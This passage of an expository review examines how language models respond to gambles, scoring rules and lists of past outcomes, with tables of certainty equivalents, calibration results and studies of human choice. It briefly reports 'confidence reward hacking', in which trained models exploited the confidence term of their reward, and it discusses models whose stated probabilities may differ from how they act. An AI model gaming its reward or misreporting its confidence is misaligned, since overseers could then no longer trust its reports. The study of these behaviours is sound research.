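| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

At the top of the range, Claude Opus 5 would take a sure $8.5 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million.

A fixed error about the odds cannot produce this pattern. A model that discounts the gamble by 5% behaves as if its chance of the larger prize were 45%, and one that discounts it by 15% behaves as if the chance were 35%. To explain Opus 5's choices by belief alone, we would have to suppose that it thinks a coin flip is less likely to win when more money is at stake. Fixed probability weighting cannot explain the pattern either, because the stated probability is always one half and would always get the same weight.

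Curved utility explains part of the pattern. Someone with modest savings whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth would show almost no discount at $10 and about 13% at $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices roughly follow this pattern, with a gentler curve. But Rabin's argument about small bets implies that a discount of 5% or 10% on a $10 gamble is too large to come from curved utility over wealth. A model would make the same choice at $10 if it treated the sure sum as its starting point and counted a shortfall about 1.2 times as heavily as an equal gain.

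Mikaelson and colleagues are unsure of the cause. They suggest that the models may be reproducing human behaviour from their training data, since people in experiments become more cautious as the stakes rise. Safety training may also have taught the models to take more care with larger decisions. Either way, a company would be relying on the wrong measurement if it tested a model's caution with $1,000 and then had the model manage a retirement fund.

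### What Claude Opus 5's caution measures

Claude Opus 5 was the most cautious of the frontier models overall but also the least stable, meaning that its certainty equivalent varied the most. Across repeated runs of the same question, the standard deviation was 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Switching between showing the sure amounts together and showing them one at a time changed Opus 5's certainty equivalent by 1.459 tokens and did not change the other three models'. One passage of the paper mistakenly calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable" based on these figures.

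Opus 5 was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one of these, about its own autonomy, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or accept an even chance of making 80 or 10. The gamble averages 45, but Opus 5 chose the 14 in the reply that the researchers print.

The model's written reasons suggest that its choice was not simply a dislike of risk. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake, in which case 80 is not necessarily better than 14. It also reasoned that a framework prone to errors was probably unreliable even if the good outcome occurred, which is a belief about something the stated odds do not cover. An observer who inferred a risk attitude from the choice would mislabel both this belief and the model's view of what independent decisions are worth.

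The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate risk attitude from how much the model values additional units of a good. They also found that some scenarios left the goal unclear. In a choice between crops, for example, much of the variation in the model's choices depended on whether the prompt included a sentence telling it to maximize the quantity. A model that takes the safe crop until someone tells it to maximize the harvest may have been guessing what its user wanted.

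The newer Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, so the researchers left it out of the main comparison. Opus 5 had refused none of 17,750 requests. Opus 5.5 refused every question about tokens for itself. On the autonomy question, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first, which suggests it was reacting to the wording rather than the decision.

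### Linking the tokens to something else

In most of these questions, the tokens were worth nothing. To test whether consequences matter, the researchers kept the gamble the same and added a short explanation of what the tokens would determine. In one version, more tokens meant more GPU cores, the processors that AI models run on. In another, more tokens meant stronger "steering" of future responses toward helpful and aligned behaviour. The model made these choices for itself or for another AI. When it chose for a person, each token was worth $10.

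The table gives each model's certainty equivalent without a consequence, and the change when the researchers added one. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. The table excludes choices the models made for another AI.

| Model | For itself | Change with GPU cores | Change with steering | For a person | Change with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
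| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | −0.51* | −1.06* | 7.98 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 9.48 | −0.25* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.50 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.10 | −0.67* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | −0.10 | −0.45* | 9.46 | −0.35* |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | −0.29* | −0.73* | 7.76 | +0.39* |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | −0.14 | −0.20 | 8.34 | +0.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | −0.06 | −0.32* | 9.58 | +0.06 |
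| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 0.00 | Not measurable | 9.50 | −0.10* |

All the models except GPT-5.6 Sol, eight of the nine, responded to at least one consequence. Of 42 valid comparisons, including those for another AI, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those were toward the sure amount.

The changes are consistent in direction but small. Only two of the 18 exceed one token, the distance between neighbouring sure amounts, and both occurred when Opus 5 was steered. In the other 16, a model changed its answer some of the time at one or two points on the ladder. Llama's change, from 10.44 to 10.12, stays within the range where a neutral model would be breaking ties. Even Opus 5's token choices were all close to what the researchers had predicted from its choices between bare numbers, so the researchers did not count any of those choices as an effect of context.

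Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 were much more cautious when choosing for a person than for themselves, even with no money involved. But the researchers had asked each model to estimate what the person would prefer, so a cautious choice may reflect the model's belief that people dislike risk rather than its own risk preference.

None of the models received any processors, steering or money, and the researchers did not try to convince them that they would. So the experiment cannot show that a model wants these things. People become more cautious when they gamble for real money, and a model that had learned this from published experiments could imitate the shift. The consequences were also vague, because there was no exchange rate between tokens and processors. A model might reasonably suppose that the first few extra cores help more than later ones, which alone would favour the sure amount.

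### A scoring rule stated in the prompt

The same doubt applies to paying a model for honest probabilities. For a language model, "incentive compatible" could describe a rule stated in the prompt, a rule that set the reward during training, or a rule whose payments someone actually delivers. Evidence that one of these produces honest reports doesn't show that the others do.

Suppose a prompt states that the model will earn points under the quadratic rule. The model can't exchange these points for anything, so the rule gives it a reason to report the probability it believes only if it understands the rule and treats a higher expected score as its goal. It must also have no stronger reason to report something else, such as a habit of sounding confident.

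In one study, offering models money in the prompt barely changed their accuracy. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, solving small sudokus and counting zeros in a grid. Each model attempted each task 20 times under every set of instructions. Accuracy was 68.1% when the prompt said there was no pay and 68.6% when it offered $0.50 for each correct answer. Telling the model to act as a human participant made no difference either, with 68.6% in both cases. Some p-values in the paper's tables are above 1, which is impossible, but each percentage comes from 3,680 answers, so an effect of three points would probably have been visible.

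Belotti and colleagues explain this by saying that a language model has no effort to adjust and always works at its maximum. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) suggests that this is too strong, because models can do better when the prompt tells them to. In its experiment, seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations. Adding an appeal to work hard produced the better text in 76.8% of decided comparisons, as judged by a panel of other models that didn't see the instructions.

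Zhou and Ackerman asked whether something a model prefers would have the same effect. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people from one country or another, or adopting one of two policies. They fitted a utility function to the choices, and it predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so by this standard the models had coherent preferences.

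The researchers then used the ranked outcomes as prizes. A prompt told the model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Across 8,400 pairs of texts, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with the prize making no difference.

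The results count against several explanations for this failure. Small stakes don't seem to explain it, because larger differences in utility did not produce larger effects, and even saving 1,000 lives did no better than offering nothing. The models could have done better, because the appeal to work hard improved the same kinds of text. Letting them reason before writing essays didn't help. The models also took the described outcome into account, because when a win would fund something harmful, their texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts written with no outcome attached. Safety training may have taught them to hold back in such cases, whereas nothing taught them to work harder for a policy they ranked highly.

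These experiments also help interpret the token gambles, where a model may choose a safer option when processors are at stake because the description changes which answer seems appropriate. Such a choice does not mean the model would take any action to obtain processors. The 94.4% figure shows that a utility function can predict one kind of choice very well and still fail to predict behaviour in the next task.

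But neither experiment asked for probabilities, and effort is a poor substitute. Writing a better essay takes work, whereas a model can report 0.9 as easily as 0.7. A stated scoring rule might therefore change a report even if a promised bonus never improves an essay. The rule might act as an instruction, as the appeal to work hard did, rather than as a payment.

### A scoring rule used as the training reward

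Training does not require the model to want anything. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. An honest report is the best answer if the average score is highest when the model reports the true probability. The program must also be able to check the outcomes, and the training questions must resemble those the model will face later.

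The usual reward for reasoning models, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, fails this condition. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one with a 70% chance of being right and the other with a 30% chance. The first scores 0.7 on average and the second 0.3, so training pushes the model toward giving the first answer every time. *SanSi* (2026) says such a reward "trains the answer, not the probability". *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) likewise predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident.

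Both papers describe a simple correction, which is to subtract from the reward the probability that the model gave to the answer it chose. Suppose the model gives the first answer a probability of 90% and the second 10%. The first now earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, and the second earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Training therefore shifts probability from the first to the second, and stops when the model reaches 70% and 30%, where both earn zero. If d is an answer's true probability and p the model's, the average adjustment to the model is:

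Σ (d − p) × ∇p = −½ × ∇ Σ (p − d)²

Here ∇ is the gradient, which measures how a quantity changes when the model's parameters are adjusted slightly, and each sum runs over the possible answers. The right-hand side is half the negative gradient of the squared error, so on average this reward trains the model on the quadratic rule.

In *SanSi*, a model trained this way had a calibration error of 0.129 on questions similar to its training material, against 0.149 for ordinary supervised training. Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the share of answers that are right. The error was lower in each of three repeated training runs, while accuracy was about the same. The gain is modest, and the comparison was not with a right-or-wrong reward, so we can learn little from it about how much harm that reward does.

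Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made that comparison, and trained a model to state its confidence in words. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives:

(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − (q − (1 if correct, otherwise 0))²

The model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1−p), or p², which rises with p. A deliberately wrong answer reported with zero confidence would get a perfect calibration score but a total reward of zero, while an answer with a 40% chance of being right, reported with 40% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.16.

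Deliberate mistakes gain nothing, whatever the model believes, only if the squared error counts no more than correctness does. If the squared error counted double, the same honest answer would earn 0.4 − 0.48 = −0.08, and the deliberate mistake would earn more. The earlier test question had the same problem, because an accurate report could earn twice as much as a correct answer.

Some proper rules cannot safely replace the squared error. The logarithmic rule, for example, has unlimited penalties, and if the trainers added it to the correctness reward at equal weight, a model whose best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right would earn more by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other proper rules with bounded scores if correctness receives enough weight.

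They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure.

| Training reward | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other question sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
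| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for whether its answers were right was correct 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had if it had always claimed to be certain. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The proper reward nearly removed the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions it halved the error, which remained substantial.

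This is the best evidence that an incentive can make a model's probabilities more accurate, but some of the improvement may come from practice at stating confidence rather than from the scoring rule. The model trained on right or wrong answers was asked for its confidence only after training. When the researchers trained a separate model to predict which of its answers were right, the calibration error fell to 0.07 on familiar questions but was still 0.24 on unfamiliar ones.

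*RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same reward and also draws on the confidence the model expresses while reasoning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) examines a wider family of rewards, in which the bonus for a correct answer can vary with the stated confidence. It reports "confidence reward hacking" on practical datasets, meaning that models learned to exploit the confidence part of the reward. Training may not produce honest confidence reports even when they provably earn the highest reward.

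The reward depends on how closely the model's reported probabilities match observed frequencies, not on whether the model acts on them. A model could therefore learn to report a well-calibrated 60% and still decide as if the probability were 43%. Better calibration makes a report more useful for predicting events, but a developer who wants to explain a refused bet must still show that the model used the reported probability when it made the choice.

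### A consequence that someone delivers

With human participants, incentive compatibility normally assumes that the experimenter will pay. For a deployed model, that would mean giving it a reward that depends on its score after it reports. Truthful reporting is then the model's best answer only if it expects any reward it earns to be delivered, chooses its reports partly to get the reward, and values the reward equally whether or not the event occurs.

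The evidence in this section is the weakest because the token gambles, $0.50 bonuses and sponsored outcomes were all unfulfilled promises. Models might respond more or less strongly to real offers. A model might ignore a promise because it recognises a test, or respond to one because it has read how people respond.

A larger working budget seems a more promising prize for an agent than money. A coding agent that needs more computing time to finish a program can use it, whatever else the agent may or may not want. The researcher could also deliver the time immediately and repeat the offer, so the agent sees that accurate reports bring larger budgets.

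But computing time is worth less to an agent that no longer needs it. Suppose the agent reports the probability that it has already solved the task, and extra time is worth half as much to it if the task is solved. If it believes this probability is 0.6, its best report under the binarized rule is only 0.43. Time reserved for a later, unrelated task would be a better prize, as long as the agent gives any weight to that task.

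### Changing the rule to see whether reports move

A model that reports 0.7 under a proper scoring rule might have reported 0.7 without it. To find out, a researcher can ask the same question under an improper rule, where a different report earns the most.

One improper scoring rule gives a score of 1 minus the distance between the report and the outcome. An agent with a belief of 0.7 scores 0.58 on average by reporting 0.7 and 0.70 by reporting 1. The best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it. Another improper rule subtracts the squared distance instead, but doubles that penalty when the event happens. If the belief is p, the best report is then 2p/(1+p), which is higher than p but below 1.

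| Rule stated to the model | Best report with a belief of 0.7 | Best report with a belief of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (proper) | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Plain distance (improper) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Squared error, doubled if the event happens (improper) | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| The same payment for any report | Any | Any |

The test should begin with probabilities the researcher has stated, as Danz and colleagues did with their urns, so that the honest answer is known. Each rule needs a fresh conversation, many repetitions and several wordings. The doubled penalty is especially useful for telling whether a model follows the score or merely becomes bolder whenever a prompt mentions scoring. A model that merely becomes bolder would probably raise its reports under every rule, whereas one that follows the score should move from 0.70 to about 0.82 under the doubled penalty and to 1 under plain distance.

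If the reports move as the table predicts, the stated score influences them, which gives some reason to expect honest reports under the proper rule. It also means that the same model will misreport its belief when a badly designed rule rewards misreporting. If the reports stay at 0.7, something other than the rule keeps them honest. The model may have learned to state probabilities truthfully whatever the score, which a developer might well prefer.

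A model may also stay at 0.7 because it hasn't worked out what the rule rewards. The researcher can check this by asking, in a separate conversation, which report would earn the most for someone with a belief of 0.7. A model that correctly answers 1 under the distance rule, but reports 0.7 when it is being scored itself, understands the incentive and does not act on it. Adding a squared-error rule to the prompt cannot separate these cases, because the honest report is also the highest-scoring one under that rule.

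A researcher could make the same comparison in training by taking two copies of a model, training them on the same questions, and penalizing one for the squared error of its stated confidence and the other for the absolute error. If the reward shapes the reports, the second copy's reports should move toward 0 and 1. Both copies would practice stating their confidence, which would remove the difference in practice that complicates Damani and colleagues' result.

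To test whether delivering a reward matters, the researcher would need to vary both the rule that sets the reward and whether agents receive what they earn. Under each rule, all the agents would read the same promise of computing time, but some would receive the amount they had earned and others a fixed amount. If only the agents that received their earnings came to shift their reports with the rule, the delivery would matter. If both groups shifted equally from the start, the wording of the offer would be enough to explain the shift.

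## The same gamble described in numbers or shown as past outcomes

The token gambles came with stated odds, but an agent at work is more likely to have only a record of past outcomes. People choose differently in these two situations even when the true odds are the same, a difference psychologists call the description-experience gap.

In 2003, Greg Barron and Ido Erev had people choose repeatedly between two unlabelled buttons and learn from the payoffs. One button always paid 3, and the other had an 80% chance of paying 4 and otherwise paid nothing. Across the rounds, people chose the risky button 63% of the time. When Kahneman and Tversky had described the same options in numbers, only 20% of people chose the risky one. People who read the description acted as if they gave the rare outcome, getting nothing, more weight than its 20% chance deserves, while people who learned by pressing acted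 as if they gave it less.

The people at the buttons had also chosen many times instead of once. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) removed that difference in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half the students read the odds. The other half drew sample payoffs from each option for as long as they liked, then made one choice for real money. In each group, 25 students answered each problem.

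| Option with the higher average payoff | Other option | Chose the higher average after reading the odds | Chose the higher average after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
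| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. All six differences are in the direction one would expect if sampling makes people give rare events too little weight, although the one in the second row could be due to chance.

### Unlucky samples, misjudged frequencies and weighting

A student who samples the gamble's outcomes and then turns down the 10% chance of 32 may never have drawn a 32. She may have drawn one but misremembered how often it came up. Or she may know the frequency and give it too little weight when she chooses. Her belief about the probability is wrong only in the first two cases.

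An event of probability 0.1 is absent from 35% of samples of ten draws (0.9^10), appears once in 39%, and appears more than once in the remaining 26%. Suppose a student trusts her sample and always takes the option with the higher average. If she has seen 32 once in ten draws, the gamble looks worth 3.2 and she takes it. If she has never seen 32, the gamble looks worthless and she takes the sure 3. So 35% of students like her would refuse the better option without disliking risk or making an arithmetic mistake.

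The Technion students drew a median of 15 times across both options, and 18 of the 25 who faced this gamble never saw the 32. Across all six problems, 78% of the students saw the rare event less often than its true odds implied. Their choices followed what they had seen. When the rare event was good, 23% of the students who had seen it less often than that chose the option containing it, compared with 58% of the others.

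Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, tested the three explanations by having 46 students sample payoffs, choose, and estimate how probable each payoff was. The estimates were close to the frequencies each student had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97 and a typical error of 6 percentage points. Prospect theory, which assumes that people overweight rare events, correctly predicted 40% of the choices when the researchers used the true odds and 63% when they used each student's own estimates. Fox and Hadar concluded that unlucky samples explain almost the whole gap. Predicting 63% of choices between two options still leaves much unexplained, but they had applied one set of average parameters to everyone.

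Later work found that unlucky samples explain only part of the gap between choices from description and choices from experience. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause, but the gap persisted when sampling error was close to zero. *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (2011) reports a gap even for outcomes as likely as heads and tails, which are too common to miss.

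*Experience and rationality under risk* (Aydogan and Gao, 2020) has the cleanest design. Each option was an urn of 20 balls, and people in the sampling group had to draw every ball without replacement before choosing, so the frequencies they saw matched the true odds. The researchers had already measured each person's utility function, so they could offer a sure sum that the person should find as good as the gamble if she did not distort its probabilities. Choosing the gamble meant that she overweighted the chance of the larger prize, and choosing the sure sum meant that she underweighted it.

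The average estimates imply that people treated a 5% chance of the larger prize as about 10% after reading it and about 5% after drawing the balls. They treated a 5% chance of missing the larger prize as 41% after reading and 33% after drawing. Experience made people overweight rare events less, but did not make them underweight rare events in general. The reduction was statistically reliable in the choices as a whole, although the two fitted curves were too imprecise to tell apart.

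Averaging can also create a false gap. In an example from Aydogan and Gao, everyone in a group draws five times. Half never see a 10% event and half see it once, a rate of 20%, so the average observed rate is exactly 10%. By the estimates for people who read the odds, a 20% chance gets a weight of about 18%, so the group's average weight is 9%. The same people would give a stated 10% chance a weight of about 14%. An analyst who looked only at group averages would conclude that experience lowers the weight of rare events, even though everyone weighted the rates they saw as they would weight stated odds.

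The two formats can also lead to different choices when nobody has made an error. Someone who reads "3 for sure" knows that nothing else can happen, while someone who has drawn seven 3s in a row does not. *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience* points out that the two groups in Hertwig's design therefore differ in what they know as well as in how they learned it. A dislike of vague odds could then change people's choices even if their best estimate of the probability were correct.

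### Twenty language models and three pairs of gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, ran a similar comparison on 20 language models and 360 people in the United States. They used three pairs of options, each in a version with gains and a version with losses, and either stated the odds or showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. A model sees the whole list at once, so it cannot stop sampling too early as the students did.

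The payoffs in each list were random draws, so their frequencies may not match the stated odds. The last column below gives the probability that the option with the lower true average has the higher average when each option's list has 20 payoffs, assuming the draws for the two options are independent.

| Option A | Option B | True averages (A, B) | Chance that the lists favour the worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
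| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00, 32.64 | 46% |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for sure | 4,000, 3,500 | 9% |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70, 0.80 | 41% |

A model that averaged every list perfectly could therefore often disagree with its own choice from the stated odds.

Ge and colleagues compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. With both formats combined, the correlation was 0.86 to 1 for the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and below 0.5 for the conversational models, which answer without long written reasoning. It was only 0.14 for people, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend not to take the higher expected payoff.

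When the researchers replaced the stated odds with lists of past outcomes, every leading model's choices moved away from those of a payoff maximiser. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and large for the conversational models. People's choices moved closer to those of a payoff maximiser.

The size of the change also shows in decisiveness, Ge and colleagues' measure of how strongly an agent's choices respond to the difference in value between two options. They capped the measure at 1,000. An agent with a decisiveness near zero chooses almost at random. The table gives the estimates for gains.

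| Agent | Type | Decisiveness with stated odds | Decisiveness with past payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Reasoning | 1,000 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 832 | 1,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 815 | 147 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Conversational | 221 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Conversational | 181 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Conversational | 27 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Conversational | 205 | 0.01 |
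| People | | 96 | 7 |

All the models answered the same questions, and GPT-5.1 stayed close to the maximiser using only the lists of past outcomes. The lists must therefore have contained enough information to choose well, so lists that were unrepresentative by chance cannot explain why the conversational models changed so much.

The conversational models may have miscounted, or they may have counted correctly and then failed to use the result. The fitted weighting curves for DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 imply that they overweighted small probabilities in the lists, so the conversational models did not clearly underweight rare events. The conversational models' choices also depended heavily on which option came first in the prompt, an effect that reflects neither a belief about the gamble nor an attitude to risk. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20. This is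 some evidence against miscounting, because a longer list is harder to count, but a longer list is also less likely to misrepresent the gamble.

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to bring a model's choices closer to the maximiser's when the odds are stated. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, chose almost exactly like the maximiser when given the odds, and the ordinary version did not. But most of the open reasoning models' choices still changed sharply when they were given lists of past outcomes. A model given a list has to count the outcomes before it can multiply and compare, and these models may be worse at counting.

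The fitted risk attitudes are less reliable than the gap itself. For GPT-5.1's choices from stated odds, one form of prospect theory gave a utility exponent of 0.87, which means risk aversion over gains, and some overweighting of small probabilities. Another form gave 1.33, which means risk seeking, and some underweighting. Both forms reproduce its choices almost perfectly. An agent that always chooses the gamble with the higher average payoff in three pairs reveals very little about the curvature of its utility function, and Ge and colleagues warn against reading the estimates as precise.

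### A hundred choices in a row

Barron and Erev's participants learned while they were choosing. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) gave language models the same kind of task in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, two small models from 2024, each chose between two options 100 times. After every round, they saw what they had earned and what the other option would have paid. In some runs the earlier rounds were part of the conversation, and in others every new prompt listed the full history. A group of 110 people did the same tasks.

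In one task, the safe option gave 0 points, and the risky option gained 1 point nine times in ten but lost 10 otherwise. The risky option lost 0.1 points on average, yet the models took it in 74% to 90% of rounds and people in 71%. Another task reversed the signs, so the risky option usually lost 1 point but occasionally gained 10. It gained 0.1 points on average, but the models took it in only 14% to 49% of rounds, compared with 28% for people.

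The same agents mostly accepted one gamble and mostly refused the other, so neither a general taste for risk nor a general dislike of it fits these choices. Both choices fit agents that act as if the rare event will not happen. They also fit a utility function that flattens for both gains and losses, so that 10 points matter less than nine times as much as one point. The percentages alone don't show whether the agents' beliefs ignore rare events or their utility curves in this way.

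An agent with fixed utility and a settled belief should keep choosing the same way, but the models abandoned the risky option right after it lost 10 and had mostly returned to it one round later. On average, 78% to 91% of their choices matched whichever option had paid more in the previous round, compared with 67% for people. When two options always paid off in opposite rounds, the figures were 87% to 100% for the models and 58% for people. An agent that always picked the option that had just paid more would choose the risky one about 90% of the time in the first task and 10% in the second, without estimating its average payoff.

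Listing the full history in each prompt helped only a little and not consistently. Each agent saw the rare event about ten times over the 100 rounds, so unlucky samples are not the main cause. Hertwig's students also gave more weight to recent payoffs. The second half of each student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. But over the 100 rounds, people's sensitivity to a rare event was lowest three rounds after it and then grew again, possibly because they were looking for a pattern in the payoffs.

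Other models have learned well from outcomes in a different task. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested five models on the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players draw cards from four decks that give rewards and occasional penalties. The models' scores were close to the best possible. They were more sensitive than people to how often penalties came, and they spread their choices less evenly over the two good decks.

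Unlucky samples become a problem again when an agent sees only the results of its own choices. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents repeatedly delegated work to one of two other agents, 50 times in each of 30 runs. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. An agent that does this gathers almost no further evidence about the one it stopped choosing, so its estimate of that agent's chance of success could accurately summarize what it has seen and still be wrong.

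### What a gap between the formats can identify

A gap between a model's choices in the two formats shows that the format affects the choice, but not that the model holds a wrong probability. The gap could come from a list of outcomes that by chance doesn't match the true odds, a miscount, probability weighting, a dislike of unknown odds or the order of the options. Fox and Hadar asked their students how often each payoff had occurred, but neither Ge and colleagues nor Horowitz and Plonsky asked their models.

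A researcher could rule out chance differences between the list and the stated odds by building lists of past payoffs that match those odds exactly. For a 10% chance of 32, the list would contain 20 payoffs in random order, two of them 32. The researcher would ask for a choice in one conversation and for the number of 32s in another. A model that reports one or four has misjudged the frequency. If it reports two but chooses differently than it does with a stated 10%, miscounting is probably not the reason, provided it uses the same count when choosing.

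The model's probability for the next payoff can still differ from the share of successes it counted. Someone who starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely should estimate the probability of success as 3/22, or 14%, after two successes in 20 draws, and as 1/12, or 8%, after none in ten. A model could therefore count correctly and still reasonably act on a figure other than 10% in the first case. The researcher can prevent this by telling the model that the next payoff will be picked at random from the list itself, which makes the probability exactly 2 in 20. Aydogan and Gao did something similar with their urns.

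### When the agent does not accept the stated probability

Describing the odds also has a weakness, because the agent may not act on the probability stated in the prompt. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of parents who read that up to 1 child in 1,000 develops a high fever after a vaccination. A doctor knows the same figure but has also vaccinated many children and almost never seen the fever. If she worries about it less than the parents do, we can't tell from the published figure alone which probability she is using.

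A language model may be in the doctor's position, because its training data contain a great deal about how such things usually turn out. Suppose a prompt gives a software repair a 60% chance of success, while similar repairs in the training data succeeded about 30% of the time. If the model gives both figures equal weight in log odds, it will act as if the chance were about 45% and refuse an even-money bet on the repair, even though it counts gains and losses equally. Asking for the probability may not reveal this, since the model can repeat the 60% from the prompt.

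Varying the stated figure does not settle the matter either. Aydogan and Gao describe probability weighting with a curve that one can write as:

log(w/(1−w)) = log δ + γ × log(p/(1−p))

Here p is the stated probability and w is the weight it receives in the choice. The doubting model follows the same equation, with γ equal to 0.5 and δ equal to the square root of its own prior odds, or about 0.65. As long as the prize is always paid only if the repair succeeds, a model that doubts the prompt and a model that accepts it but weights probabilities this way will make the same choices.

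The opposite bet, an even-money bet that the repair will fail, distinguishes the two models. The prompt gives failure a 40% chance. The doubting model puts the chance of failure at 55%, so it accepts. The weighting model refuses because its δ stays at 0.65 for whichever outcome wins the prize, which gives the 40% chance a weight of about 35%. Someone else must carry out the repair, because the model could otherwise make it fail.

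An agent that suspects the game is rigged against it would also refuse both bets, and its behaviour would look like probability weighting. People can inspect an urn, but a model usually has to rely on the prompt's statement that a draw is fair. For invented gambles, a researcher could give the model a tool that runs the random draw and allow unlimited test draws before it chooses.

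## Coding contracts: asking a model for its chance of success before it bets on itself

In the gambles so far, a coin or a random draw settled the outcome. An agent at work more often bets on itself, by starting a task it may not be able to finish when failing is worse than not trying. Nobody can tell the agent its odds, so a researcher who wants to explain its choice has to ask the agent to estimate them. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did this when they offered language models paid programming jobs. They concluded that the models overestimate their chances of success and are risk averse given the chances they report. The evidence for overconfidence is good, but the evidence for risk aversion depends on what the reported numbers mean.

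### Nine contracts in a row

Each contract was to write a Python function from BigCodeBench, a public set of 1,140 programming tasks with automatic tests. Correct code earned $1 and wrong code cost $1, though the dollars existed only in the conversation. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether the code passed. If it declined, it never found out whether it would have succeeded. It saw nine contracts in sequence, with all the earlier ones still in view.

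To control the odds, the researchers found 271 tasks that every model in the original group could solve and 193 that every one of them failed. They used each of the 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks once, so half the tasks at every position were solvable, whatever had come before. On average, a model that accepts every contract breaks even, as does one that declines every contract, and a model that could tell the tasks apart perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

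Nobody told the models that half the tasks were too hard for them, so an overestimate on the first contract is partly excusable. But by the ninth, a model that had accepted most contracts had seen itself fail several times.

### From thresholds to a utility function

Barkan and colleagues assume that a model values its total profit so far, w, according to some utility function u(w). They sorted each model's decisions by its profit at the time, from −$8 to $8. Within each group, they looked for the reported probability that best separates the contracts the model accepted from those it declined. A model whose report equals this threshold, p, should find accepting and declining equally good:

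p × u(w+1) + (1−p) × u(w−1) = u(w)

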